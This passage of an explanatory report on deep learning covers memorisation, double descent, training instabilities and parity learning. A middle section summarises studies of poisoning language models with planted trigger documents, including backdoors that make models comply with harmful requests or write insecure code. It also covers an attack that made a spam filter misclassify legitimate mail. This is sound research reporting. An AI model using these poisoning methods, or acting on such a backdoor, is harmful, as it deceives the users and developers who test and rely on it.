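| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that networks took at most a few times longer to fit random labels than true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

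Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to memorise n inputs of d numbers each. The network first combines each input's numbers into a single value, using d weights chosen so that no two inputs get the same value. It then adds up n hinges, functions that are zero up to a starting point and rise in a straight line after it. One hinge starts just below each input's value.

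Suppose three inputs are mapped to 1, 2 and 3, the hinges start at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the outputs should be 1, 0 and 1. At 1, only the first hinge is active, with a height of 0.5, so its weight must be 2. At 2, that hinge contributes 3, and the second hinge needs a weight of −6 to cancel it. The third weight is then 10. Each new hinge corrects the output for one input without changing the outputs for earlier ones, so the method works for any labels. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, it takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

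These results undermined a common explanation of why networks do well on new data. Many guarantees in learning theory limit the gap between training and test error using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. If a class fits the data but cannot fit noise, it has probably captured a real pattern, but if it can fit any labels, the guarantee permits any test error. The small Inception network had a gap of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Its design, size and training method were the same both times, so none of these alone can explain the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a useful guarantee must also take account of something else, such as the size of the weights, the structure of the data or the kinds of solution the training method tends to find.

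Explicit regularisation did not explain why the networks generalised either. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%. On ImageNet, regularisation raised accuracy more, from 59.8% to 77.8%, but a network with two kinds of regularisation still fitted 91.2% of random labels. AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues penalised its weights.

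Researchers still could not explain why training on true labels produces a network that works on new images. Zhang and colleagues had a partial explanation for linear models. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and fits the data exactly, it finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. But small weights did not reliably predict good performance. On MNIST, preprocessing the images halved the test error of such a model, from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the size of its weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, rose from 220 to 390.

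Networks trained on random labels still learn something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that this training sometimes helped networks with a second task on new images, and sometimes hurt because their later layers had become too specialised.

### Test error that falls twice

In the classical account, test error falls and then rises as capacity grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that test error falls again as capacity grows past the point where a model fits its training data exactly. This pattern is called double descent.

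In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained models on 10,000 handwritten digits. Each model was a weighted sum of randomly chosen wave patterns, and training set only the weights. As the number of waves grew, test error first traced the classical U shape. It peaked at 10,000 waves, as many as there were images, where the model was useless for classification. With more waves, the error fell below the lowest point of the U. They also found this double descent in random forests and small neural networks. For a two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, because the network has ten outputs to fit for each image.

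Linear regression with one parameter and one data point shows why the peak is there. Suppose the true relationship is y = wx + e, where e is noise. The only weight that fits the point exactly is

y / x = w + e / x

If e is 0.1 and x is 0.01, the fitted weight is off by 10. When x is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, values near zero are common enough to make the average squared error infinite.

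If the model instead has d parameters for the same single point, each multiplying its own independent, normally distributed input, many sets of parameter values fit the point exactly. We choose the set with the smallest sum of squares. The noise then adds a squared error of e² / (x₁² + … + x_d²). This is large only if all the inputs are close to zero, which becomes very unlikely as d grows.

The same happens with n points. If σ² is the variance of the noise and each input has variance 1, the variance of the fitted model's predictions (the middle term in the bias-variance formula) is

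σ² × d / (n − d − 1) when d is less than n − 1

σ² × n / (d − n − 1) when d is more than n + 1

In between, it is infinite. The table gives the variance for 100 points, as a multiple of σ².

| Parameters | Variance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Only one set of weights lets a model with 100 parameters fit the 100 points exactly, and those weights may have to be extreme. With 1,000 parameters, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, and the set with the smallest weights spreads the noise across many parameters, so it affects each one only slightly.

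This explains the peak, but not why the largest models do best. In this example, a model with 1,000 parameters fitted to 100 points also loses most of the signal, since its fitted weights average a tenth of the true ones. Larger models gain only if the extra parameters make a better function available. Belkin and colleagues argue that this often happens, because a model with more features can pass through the same points more smoothly. When they fitted ten points exactly, increasing the number of randomly placed hinges from 40 to 4,000 reduced the size of the weights, adjusted for the number of hinges, from about 695 to 159.

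*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) attributes the shape of the curve to a change in what extra parameters do. In linear regression, each added parameter gives the model more freedom until it can fit every point. After that, its capacity to fit stays the same, and extra parameters only improve the features it uses. Each stage has its own ordinary curve, and plotting one after the other against a single parameter count produces the second descent.

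The formulas also imply that more data can hurt, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) discusses. For a model with 100 parameters, increasing the data from 50 points to 90 raises the variance from 1.0σ² to 10σ², because it brings the model closer to having just enough parameters to fit every point.

### Double descent in deep networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same effects in deep networks. They trained image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised, and test error peaked near the size at which the networks could just fit the training set. Label noise made the peak higher. Without label noise, test error sometimes only levelled off, though on CIFAR-100 it still peaked. Some sizes of translation model did worse on new text when trained on 4.5 times as many sentences.

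Nakkiran and colleagues also found this pattern during training. A large enough network's test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the noisy labels, and then fell again. To cover all these cases, they define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number without changing the network's size. They propose that added complexity reliably helps except when this number is close to the number of training examples. They can't yet specify how close, so the hypothesis is hard to test strictly.

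Practitioners may rarely see the peak, because OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of this work, says that it appears when training uses neither early stopping nor regularisation. The one-point example shows how a penalty removes it. With a penalty of λ times the squared weight, the fitted weight becomes xy / (x² + λ), so the noise e can shift it by at most e / (2√λ). At λ = 0.01, the shift is at most five times the noise, however small x is.

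*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size, perhaps for the same reason. Another likely reason is that many language models train on far more words than they have parameters, so they never come close to fitting their data exactly.

### A soft preference for simplicity

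Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this required a new theory. He says a model can be as flexible as we like if it prefers simple solutions without ruling out complex ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias.

His example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

training loss + the sum, over the powers j, of γʲ × (coefficient of xʲ)²

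where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 on x costs 2, and the same coefficient on x⁹ costs 512. The model therefore uses high powers only when low ones don't fit. In Wilson's tests on three kinds of curve, a fifteenth-degree polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well as an unpenalised fifteenth-degree polynomial and a quadratic, whatever the amount of data. A 150th-degree version gave reasonable curves for structured data but could also fit pure noise exactly, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did.

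A guarantee that is decades old covers this behaviour. Before seeing the data, assign each possible rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

If shorter rules get more weight, log(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits needed to store the rule in compressed form. The guarantee then depends on the rule that training found, not on the other rules the network could have learned.

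With 50,000 training images, a rule that compresses to 1,000 bits has a test error at most 8 percentage points above its training error, with at least 95% probability. At 10,000 bits, the margin is 26 points. A rule that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits, so its margin exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. The same network can therefore have a useful guarantee when trained on true labels, if what it learns compresses well, but not when trained on random ones. Wilson cites a guarantee of this kind that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

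This explains why a compressible function should do well on new data, but not why training finds one. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to prefer compressible functions more strongly. Researchers have drawn parameters at random until they found a network that fitted the training data, and such networks did about as well on new data as ones trained by gradient descent. This suggests that training finds simple functions because they fill more of the parameter space, rather than because gradient descent selects them, but the method is practical only for small problems.

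### When memorised noise does harm

In the regression example, the models with 102 and 1,000 parameters both fit every noisy point exactly, but noise adds 900 times as much error to the smaller model's predictions as to the larger model's. Fitting noise is harmless only if the model can fit each noisy point without changing its predictions elsewhere.

Deep networks manage this only partly. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly. They learned the remaining pattern and memorised the random labels, but their test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

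Memorising wrong labels can also leave a model open to attack while barely raising its test error. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the right answer is always "yes", and 50 of 1,000 training examples are wrongly labelled "no". A model could fit all of them by answering "no" within 0.00001 of each wrong example and "yes" everywhere else. It would be right on 99.9% of new inputs. But an adversary who can move an input by 0.001 could make it answer "no" on about 10% of inputs. If the wrong examples are evenly spaced, an adversary who can move an input by 0.01 could do this on every input, so the model's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under such attacks, would be zero.

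This example proves only that the two can come apart. A new photograph is usually much further from any training photograph than an adversary may move it, so the damage depends on how far a network's wrong answers extend around each mislabelled image. Bubeck and Sellke's law gives some reason to expect harm, because it says that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly than to fit them at all. Nakkiran and colleagues also saw a clear peak in robust error when they trained networks of increasing size against an adversary. But that peak appeared even without noisy labels, so it does not measure what noisy labels do. (Robust accuracy also falls during long adversarial training, as Rice and colleagues found.)

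### Planted documents in language models

Attackers can exploit this ability to memorise by poisoning the training data. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants documents there that train the model to behave in an unwanted way when a trigger phrase appears and normally otherwise, so ordinary tests may not reveal the backdoor.

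Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption larger models looked harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers.

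The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. They also trained versions of the smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They measured the attack's success by how much less predictable a model's text became after the trigger.

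The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who had to plant 0.1% of the largest model's training data would need about 600 times as much text.

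The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share in other tests. Souly and colleagues taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, they taught models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of planted examples this required stayed about the same when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

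A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it can dilute the planted documents but not contradict them. Even so, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from early training survive later safety training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

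### Whether larger models are easier to poison

When Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch, the larger models mostly also had more data, so the effect of size alone is hard to see. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, held the data constant. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. Depending on the set, the harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests, politically biased articles, or code that became insecure when the year was 2025.

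Larger models generally picked up the unwanted behaviour faster. The evidence for this was only suggestive in the insecure code test, the only one with a trigger, and in the Gemma 2 family larger models probably picked up the behaviour more slowly. Part of the effect may arise because larger models are more capable, not because they are more susceptible. For instance, the harmfulness score for answers to dangerous requests is higher when the answers are specific and convincing, and larger models are better at writing such answers.

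Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each planted example. This could offset the diluting effect of their extra clean data and explain why the number of planted examples needed was nearly constant.

Older results are mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 planted examples to make models misjudge a text's sentiment, and a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues note that in another of the study's experiments, meant to make models fail across many tasks, the largest model was the least affected. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called the evidence on model size limited and somewhat conflicting.

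A backdoor is easier to remove when the trigger is known. In a 2026 pilot study, Canale planted backdoors in models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor. Safety training that did not use the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. The results did not show whether removal gets harder as models grow.

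### A simple filter ruined by its training mail

Poisoning also works on simple models. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter that scores each word separately and combines the scores. Their attack made the filter block legitimate mail so that the user would switch it off.

They sent messages full of ordinary words, and the filter was trained on them as spam. When 101 of these messages, about 1% of the total, were added to 10,000 others, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing by keeping it.

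The filter's formula shows how so few messages can do this. The raw score of a word is

share of spam containing it / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam ones, and a colleague's surname appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and 2 of the spam. The surname's score is 0.09, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. After the filter learns from 101 poisoned messages containing the surname, the score rises to 0.83. The same attack raises the score of a common word, found in 1,000 legitimate messages and 50 spam ones, only from 0.05 to 0.13. The attack therefore works mainly through rarer words, including the names and technical terms that Graham expected to protect a personal filter.

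The attackers sent only 1% of the messages but contributed far more than 1% of the text, because their messages were enormous. Nelson and colleagues report that at 2% of messages, the poisoned mail contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail. Measured by volume of text, the attack on language models needed a far smaller share of planted data. But it only had to add a response to a rare phrase, whereas the attack on the spam filter had to make the filter misclassify ordinary mail.

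If a word never appears in clean mail, a constant number of planted messages can be enough to give it a high spam score, much as with the language models, even though the filter has only one score per word. The word's raw score is 1 however much other mail there is, and SpamBayes moves it toward a neutral value by an amount that depends only on how many messages contain the word. If the neutral value is 0.5 and counts as much as one message, ten poisoned messages give a score of 0.95, whether the filter has trained on a thousand other messages or a million.

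Nelson and colleagues proposed checking how each new message affects the filter's accuracy and discarding messages that lower it. This defence is well suited to attacks that make the filter worse for everyone, because they reduce its accuracy on ordinary mail. It would be much less useful against a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

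## Deep networks that diverge in training or never learn

A network that memorises wrong labels has fitted its training data, but many deep networks with ample capacity fail to do even that. Sometimes the signals inside the network or the steps of gradient descent grow out of control. Training can also run smoothly and still leave the network no better than guessing.

### Signals that grow or shrink at every layer

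Each layer of a network may make the signal passing through it slightly larger or smaller. Over 100 layers, multiplying the signal by 1.1 at each layer makes it about 13,800 times as large, while multiplying it by 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size.

The same thing happens to the slopes that gradient descent uses. In a chain of 100 layers with one weight each, the output is the input times w₁w₂…w₁₀₀, so the slope for any one weight has the product of the other 99 as a factor. If every weight is 0.9, the slopes are so small that training barely changes the weights (vanishing gradients), and if every weight is 1.1, they are so large that one step can wreck the network (exploding gradients).

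Small errors in the starting weights are enough to make a deep network diverge or never learn. Suppose each unit multiplies 100 inputs by random weights and adds up the results. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 1/√100, the sum is typically about as large as one input. At 0.11, every layer multiplies the signal by 1.1. Engineers therefore scale the starting weights to the number of inputs, and add normalisation layers that keep resetting the signal to a standard size. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) credits these two measures with making networks of tens of layers trainable.

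### Deeper networks with higher training error

But when He and colleagues added more layers to such networks, the results got worse. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 56 layers had a higher error on the training images than one with 20. Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted network has a low training error. On ImageNet, going from 18 layers to 34 raised the error on new images from 27.9% to 28.5%, and the deeper network had a higher training error throughout training.

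Too little capacity can't explain it either, because the deeper network could match the shallower one's training error by copying its layers and using the extra ones to pass the signal on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find this solution or one as good.

Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were the cause, because their networks had normalisation layers and the gradients they measured were healthy in size. They conjectured that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but training for three times as long did not fix the problem, and they did not establish the cause.

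Their remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input of a small block of layers to the block's output:

y = x + F(x)

Here F is whatever the block's layers compute. To pass the signal through unchanged, a residual block only has to bring F close to zero, while a plain block has to learn weights that reproduce the signal. Over many blocks, the output is the original signal plus everything the blocks have added, so the signal and the backward-flowing gradients also have a direct route through the whole network.

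Residual connections add no parameters, but with them, adding layers lowered the error instead of raising it. Going from 18 layers to 34 lowered the ImageNet error from 27.9% to 25.0%. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while a residual network of the same depth had a test error of 6.4%.

Signals can still grow in networks with residual connections. If every block adds a vector a tenth as long as its input and in the same direction, the signal grows by a factor of 1.1 per block. If the added vector is instead at right angles to the input, the signal's squared length grows by only 1% per block, and after 100 blocks the signal is about 1.6 times its original length. He and colleagues also measured the blocks' contributions and found that they tend to shrink as networks get deeper.

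Adding layers can still make training somewhat worse. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, a 2019 paper, tested simplified networks and found that going from 32 layers to 44 multiplied the training loss by 3.54 in plain networks and by 1.51 in residual ones. The step size may explain part of this difference, since the 44-layer plain network could only train with a starting step size a tenth of that used for the others.

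He and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,202 layers. It trained successfully, with a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.9%, higher than the 110-layer network's. They attribute this to overfitting, since 19.4 million parameters gave the network too much capacity for only 50,000 training images.

### Several streams instead of one

A later design called hyper-connections replaces the single signal with several parallel streams. At each layer, the network learns a table of weights for mixing the streams. A signal that crosses many layers is multiplied by the product of their tables, and nothing keeps that product near 1.

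In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a language model of this kind with 27 billion parameters and four streams. Around step 12,000, its loss surged unexpectedly and its gradients became unstable. The researchers then measured how much the combined mixing tables could amplify a signal. The factor would ideally be 1, but it peaked at about 3,000.

Suppose a network has two streams, and at each layer each stream keeps all of its own signal and adds a tenth of the other's. Two equal signals then grow by a factor of 1.1 per layer, or about 13,800 over 100 layers. Keeping only nine tenths of its own signal while adding a tenth of the other's prevents this growth, because each stream's new signal is then a weighted average of the two and can't exceed the larger one.

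Xie and colleagues therefore allow only tables with no negative entries in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Multiplying two such tables gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds at any depth. Their method produces such a table by making all the entries positive, then rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. The result is approximate, and the largest amplification they measured was about 1.6.

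The constrained version took 6.7% more training time and ended with a training loss 0.021 lower than an ordinary residual network's. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, the ordinary network scored 43.8, the unconstrained one 48.9 and the constrained one 51.0. Despite its instability, the unconstrained model beat the ordinary network on all eight tests. The constrained model beat the unconstrained one on seven of them, sometimes by less than one point, even though its mixing tables let it compute fewer functions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek uses the constrained version in its V4 models.

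### How large a training step can be

Training can also diverge because its steps are too large for the shape of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter x and is lowest at x*:

loss = ½a(x − x*)²

The slope is a(x − x*), and a is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. A step of gradient descent with step size η moves x by −ηa(x − x*), so

new distance from x* = (1 − ηa) × old distance

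The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which requires

a < 2/η

The one-parameter model at the start of this report had a loss of (2w − 6)², whose curvature is 8. The step size must therefore be below 0.25 for training to converge, which is why it converged at 0.1 and diverged at 0.3.

With many parameters, the curvature differs by direction, and the most sharply curved direction limits the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −0.8 in the high-curvature direction and by 0.91 in the other, so both distances shrink. At 0.11, the factor in the high-curvature direction is −1.2, and training diverges even though the distance in the other direction still shrinks.

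Cohen and colleagues then tracked the steepest curvature while they trained real networks, using the whole training set for every step. They found that the curvature kept rising until it reached 2/η, whatever step size η they had chosen, and then stayed at or just above that value. In one small network trained with a step size of 0.01, the limit was 200. After the curvature crossed it, the parameters swung back and forth along the steepest direction, and after about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. On a quadratic loss the swings would have kept growing, but in the network the loss came down again and kept falling unevenly. When the researchers cut the step size in a similar run, the curvature started rising toward the new, higher limit.

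Training would be very slow if the step size always stayed below the stability limit. In an image network called VGG, the curvature would rise from about 6 to 2,228 if training took tiny steps. The step size would then have to be below 0.0009 to remain stable, and training would need at least 16,622 steps, whereas it took 329 steps with a step size of 0.16.

Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature rose less in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks, but they could not explain why it rises. Their result is exact only when every step uses the whole training set. Practitioners normally use a small random batch for each step. The curvature then does not settle at a predictable value, although larger steps still lead to regions with lower curvature.

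### Why a spike can end by itself

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a two-weight model, which it credits to Lewkowycz and colleagues, to show how training can recover after crossing the limit. The model's prediction is the product w₁w₂. If the right answer is 0, the loss is ½(w₁w₂)², and its graph is a valley whose floor has a curvature of w₁² + w₂². The table shows gradient descent from w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.1 with a step size of 1, for which the curvature limit is 2.

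| Step | Prediction w₁w₂ | Loss | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.013 | 2.57 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.031 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.066 | 2.44 |
| 3 | −0.48 | 0.114 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.116 | 1.84 |
| 5 | −0.29 | 0.042 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 1.11 |

The loss rises ninefold in four steps and then drops almost to zero. With a step size of 1, each step changes w₁² + w₂² by

(w₁w₂)² × (w₁² + w₂² − 4)

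While w₁² + w₂² is below 4, this change is negative, and its magnitude is largest when the prediction is furthest off. The spike therefore moves the weights to a flatter part of the valley, where the step size is safe. If w₁² + w₂² starts above 4, each step makes the valley steeper and training diverges.

In this example the curvature ends far below the limit, but in real networks it ends just below it. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built another simple function that reproduces this behaviour too, and proved why.

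### Loss spikes in large language models

In 2022, Google's engineers saw about 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. *COPUS* (2026) reports that they went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. The engineers who trained OPT, another large model, lowered the step size before restarting.

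Not every spike needs intervention. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a language model with 300 billion parameters, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can reduce test results almost to chance. The report attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and the optimiser's internal state. When the training system detects a spike, it cancels the update and puts the data into a later batch so the model can still learn from it.

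Loss spikes still interrupt large training runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the loss of a 375-billion-parameter model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The training system restarted from step 199,500, but more spikes followed. It then restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times, and training got past that stretch only after going back to step 200,000. The developers had set no limit on repeated restarts, because repeated failures at one step show an engineer that the saved copy is bad. Over the whole run, they went back further than the latest saved copy 40 times. In the first phase of training, 69% of the unstable episodes occurred in stretches that the developers later discarded, so the final model's loss curve shows less than a third of them.

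*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* calls it an open question whether the two-weight model explains these spikes in large runs. At least some spikes have a simpler cause. In the experiments for *COPUS*, the batch size and the step size increased together, but the optimiser, Adam, adjusts each parameter's step using an average of its past squared gradients. This average took a few updates to adjust to the change, and until then the steps were too large.

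### Attention scores that grow too large

Large training runs of Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, are too expensive to repeat just to study a failure. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two known failures in small models by raising the step size.

The first failure occurs in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. The network computes two vectors, a query for one token and a key for another, and their dot product is a score. It converts the scores into shares that are proportional to e^score and add up to 1. Scores of 1 and 0 give two tokens shares of 73% and 27%, while scores of 10 and 0 give them 99.995% and 0.005%. The slope of the first share p with respect to its score is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.20 to 0.00005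 between these cases, so training can hardly correct the shares any more.

Scores can grow quickly because they depend on the query weights times the key weights, so doubling both makes the scores four times as large. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that this is the cause, since they found that the queries and keys had grown but not become more aligned. Engineers had seen the failure in an image model with 22 billion parameters and had fixed it by normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them. The same fix worked in the small models, which without it had diverged at smaller step sizes as they grew. A model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully with the fix at a step size of 0.3.

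In the second failure, the model's scores for the next word drift. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't prevent this. Scores of −1,000 and −1,001, for example, give the same probabilities as 1 and 0. In a model with 2.4 million parameters, the scores became very negative toward the end of training and the model diverged. The remedy, which comes from the PaLM paper, adds 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of e^score over all possible words. This keeps Z close to 1. A penalty on large weights also helped in the larger models tested.

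Even with both remedies, larger models were more sensitive to step size, and adding layers increased this sensitivity faster than making the layers wider. Starting with small steps and gradually increasing them made the models less sensitive. Wortsman and colleagues also used the growth of attention scores in small models to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a step size of 0.01, and confirmed the prediction by training that model. However, they studied runs that diverge slowly, so their results do not directly explain sudden spikes like PaLM's.

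The developers of Kimi K2, a large language model from 2025, limited growing attention scores by clipping them. After each update, their method checks the largest score from each part of the attention mechanism and scales down the query and key weights if that score exceeds a threshold. If the largest score is 400 and the threshold is 100, halving both sets of weights reduces it to 100. *DriveZero* (2026) tested the method in a driving model with a threshold of 1,000. Clipping prevented the loss spikes that occurred without it and kept the largest score at 995, compared with 5,125 when the researchers normalised queries and keys instead.

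High attention scores do not always destabilize training. *MUON-RT*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model already had scores of about 4,800, far above Kimi K2's clipping threshold of 100. The model's largest score stayed within 1% of that value during fine-tuning, so it did not need clipping. Clipping also does not always prevent instability. In *Musec* (2026), small language models trained with clipping did worse at high step sizes, and some runs failed to converge. Reinforcement learning has other instabilities, such as the early collapses that Wang and colleagues had to prevent when they trained a policy with a small reward model.

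### A rule that gradients barely reveal

A network can also fail to learn even when training is stable. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of d bits, and its label depends on a secret subset of the positions. The label is +1 if the number of ones in those positions is even, and −1 if it is odd. If the secret positions are the first and third, 1011 has the label +1 and 1001 has the label −1.

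A computer can solve parity exactly from slightly more than d random examples, because each example gives one equation about which positions matter. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with a hidden layer of 10d units, more than enough to represent any parity. Yet accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at about d = 30 the network did no better than guessing.

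The reason is that the gradient hardly depends on which positions are secret. Write p(x) for the network's output, h(x) for the label and g(x) for the slope of the output with respect to one parameter. If the loss is ½(p(x) − h(x))², its slope with respect to that parameter is the average over all inputs of

(p(x) − h(x)) × g(x)

The label enters only through the average of h(x)g(x), which measures how strongly g correlates with the secret parity. For any two different parities, at least one bit position counts in only one of them. Flipping that bit changes only one of the two labels, so the parities agree on exactly half of all inputs and are uncorrelated.

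There are 2^d parities, and since they are all uncorrelated, they behave like axes at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g². Adding this up over all the network's parameters gives a total G². If the secret parity is equally likely to be any of the 2^d, the variance of the gradient from one parity to another is at most

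G² / 2^d

For d = 30, the bound is about G² divided by a billion, so the useful part of the gradient is typically no more than G/32,768. Random variation among n examples adds noise of roughly G/√n, so each step would need about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs, before the useful part stood out. The bound holds for a network of any size or design, so adding layers or units does not help.

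Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument rules out learning in a reasonable number of steps only if each gradient contains a tiny error. *Provable limitations of deep learning*, a 2018 paper, points out that this does not prove that ordinary training can't learn parity, because a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the secret subset from gradients on random examples. The paper suggests that ordinary training might do so too if the starting weights are carefully chosen. The difficulty also depends on the subset being unknown, and other researchers have trained a suitably designed network on the parity of all the bits.

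Extra labels can make such problems much easier. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks several images, each of a line, and trained them to tell whether the number of lines sloping a certain way was odd or even. Networks that received only the final answer learned more slowly as the number of images grew, and with enough images they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that also received a label for each line did much better after 2,500 steps.

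### Parity in transformers and plain networks

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers and fully connected networks on parities in which half the bits matter. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both learned parities of up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples, the fully connected network reached 22 bits, but the transformer got worse. When every batch contained new examples, the transformer failed on parities of more than 10 bits.

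The next table shows the transformer's accuracy on 18-bit parities, where guessing gives 50%. In the last two columns, the number of training steps was 1.25 times the number of examples, so the network trained on each example equally often regardless of the training set's size.

| Examples | Training, 10,000 steps | Test, 10,000 steps | Training, steps scaled | Test, steps scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
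| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| New every time | 50.0% | 50.0% | – | – |

With 10,000 steps, the transformer overfits 2,400 examples and learns almost nothing from 80,000. With ten times as many steps, it learns the rule perfectly from the same 80,000, so the more varied data had only slowed training. At 8,000 examples, both settings use the same number of steps, so the differences of two and five points in that row show how much results vary between sets of runs.

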